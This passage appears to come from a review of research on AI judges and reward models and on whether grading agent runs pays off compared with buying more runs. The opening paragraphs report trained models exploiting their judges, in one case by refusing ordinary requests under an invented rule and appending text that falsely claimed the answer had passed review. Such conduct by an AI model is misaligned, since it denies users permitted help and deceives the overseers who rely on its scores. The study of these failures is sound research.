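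With the score-only judges, every trained model eventually exploited its judge. The judge's scores rose, mostly to the maximum, while the reference judge's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores rose as well, but when the team read the answers, they found that the higher scores did not reflect success.

In the case examined most closely, the trained model had learned to refuse ordinary requests. It cited an invented rule against them and added text praising the refusal as if the answer had already passed review. The reference judge kept giving these answers high scores even after the team added warnings to its instructions. The same model won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

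The smaller judges probably learned some of the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Models trained against reasoning judges that hadn't learned to imitate that reasoning failed in the same way as models trained against score-only judges. Tests on fixed answers did little to predict these failures. A 14-billion-parameter score-only judge, using criteria written by the reference judge, scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with the reference judge, yet models trained against it failed. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored only 85.9.

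Written reasoning also took a lot of compute, with 32 GPUs used to train the models and another 32 to run the reasoning judges. Among 8-billion-parameter judges, agreement with the reference judge rose from 79.9 to 89.3 as the average length of reasoning rose from 43 to 982 tokens. Models trained against the judges with the longest reasoning also scored best with the reference judge. Training took about six times as long with judges that compared answers in pairs.

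*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a case where reasoning did not give the best results. For training a 4-billion-parameter model, the best judge it tested had 14 billion parameters and answered without reasoning. Among the judges that reasoned, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used school maths problems with known answers. A 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of a small model's answers before the model's training and 91% afterwards, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%, so the larger judge limited the harm but didn't make the model better at maths.

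Random grading errors do much less harm than consistent ones. Flipping a right-or-wrong reward at random with probability ε multiplies the average training signal by 1 − 2ε, so a 10% error rate leaves 80% of it. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with 5% to 20% random errors stayed within about a point of one trained without errors, although the margins of error were wider than that. Consistent errors do more harm because the model can learn to produce whatever is wrongly rewarded. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model rewarded only for the format of its answers used the right format 97% of the time but made only a third of the accuracy gain that correct grading produced.

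### Why long runs shift the balance

Another attempt at a long task takes as much compute as a whole run, while grading a finished run can take much less. In the coding experiments described earlier, grading added 3% to 5% to the agents' token count, although caching could make the judge's share of the compute much larger. With λ = 0.04 in Singhi's formula, 32 checks take as much compute as 1.28 runs, whereas in the maths test they took as much as 64 solutions.

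Majority voting also works only when separate runs can produce the same answer. A search agent may return a name or a date, but two correct code changes can differ in every line, and a Pokémon run has no final answer to count. To choose among runs like these, a developer needs a judge or an automatic test.

In coding, the judge often limits the result more than the number of runs does. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using a judge on SWE-bench Verified. Costs are relative to one run.

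| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Agent's own model picks one of three runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Perfect choice among three runs | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |
| Small judge checks actions within one run | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

With MiniMax-M2.7, the judge's choices added 0.4 points, whereas always choosing the best run would have added 6.7. A fourth run would not have helped without a better judge. The small judge in the last row scores each proposed action and asks the agent for alternatives only when the score is low, which happened at fewer than 4% of steps. But Zou and colleagues leave out the cost of running this 4-billion-parameter judge at every step, so the table understates the total cost.

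A judge trained for the task can choose among runs better than a larger one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on annotated failures chose among runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The chosen runs succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same runs. With a poor judge, extra runs can lower success. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) tested judges choosing among ten runs, on only 14 tasks. A judge with refined instructions raised success by 22.6 points over a single run, while GPT-5.2's choices did slightly worse than a single run.

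Grading and extra runs can also work together. *Mid-Harness* (2026) finds that checking individual actions within several runs led to higher success, at a lower estimated token cost, than only producing more runs.

### A break-even example

Suppose a run takes 25 units of compute and grading it takes g units. Five graded runs take 5 × (25 + g) units, enough for 5 + g/5 ungraded runs. Grading is the better use of compute if the judge's choice among the five succeeds more often than the best choice available without the judge among the larger number.

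When a task's answers can be compared across runs, a judge is worth using only if it does better than voting. The table assumes that each run has an independent 60% chance of being right and that all wrong runs give the same answer, which is the hardest case for voting.

| Grading cost g | Ungraded runs for the same cost | Success with voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 68.3% |
| 10 | 7 | 71.0% |
| 20 | 9 | 73.3% |
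| 50 | 15 | 78.7% |

At g = 10, the judge must raise the success rate of the chosen run by more than 2.7 points, from 68.3% to above 71.0%. At g = 50, when a check costs twice as much as the run, the judge must add more than ten points. Measured by price, the judges that chose among three coding runs in Zou's experiment cost about 4 and 10 units on this scale.

If the answers can't be compared, extra ungraded runs leave success at 60%, so adding any judge that chooses better than chance helps more than adding runs. The developer still has to decide whether the gain justifies paying for five graded runs instead of one.

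A cheaper judge is then the more serious alternative. Iyengar gives a formula for a judge that accepts or rejects each run, with a random choice among the accepted ones:

success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here N is the number of runs, s is the chance that the judge accepts a run, and a is the chance that a run succeeds and the judge accepts it. If the judge rejects every run, the attempt counts as a failure.

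Suppose each run costs 25 units and succeeds 60% of the time, and a cheap judge costs 1 unit per run and accepts 90% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones. Then the probability that a run is both successful and accepted is a = 0.54, and the probability that it is accepted is s = 0.70. Four graded runs give 76.5% success for 104 units. A better judge costs 10 units per run and accepts only 20% of failed runs. Three graded runs then give 82.3% success for 105 units, so better grading is worth more than the fourth run. The better judge would break even if it accepted about 36% of failed runs. However many runs the developer buys, the cheap judge can't raise success above a/s, or 77.1%, because the other runs it accepts are failures.

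Real runs are less independent than the table assumes. Iyengar describes a model that solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct answer 96% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time because the model almost never solved some of the problems. Further attempts therefore help less than the table suggests, so a judge doesn't have to help as much to be the better use of compute, though no judge can help on a task where every run fails.

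The judge's error rate can also change during training. In Wang's experiment, the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 27% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and 86% later in training. If the same happened to the cheap judge in this example, the highest success rate it could achieve by choosing among runs would fall from 77.1% to 61%, barely better than picking a run at random. A developer who chose the judge for its accuracy before training would need to measure that accuracy again as the agent changed.
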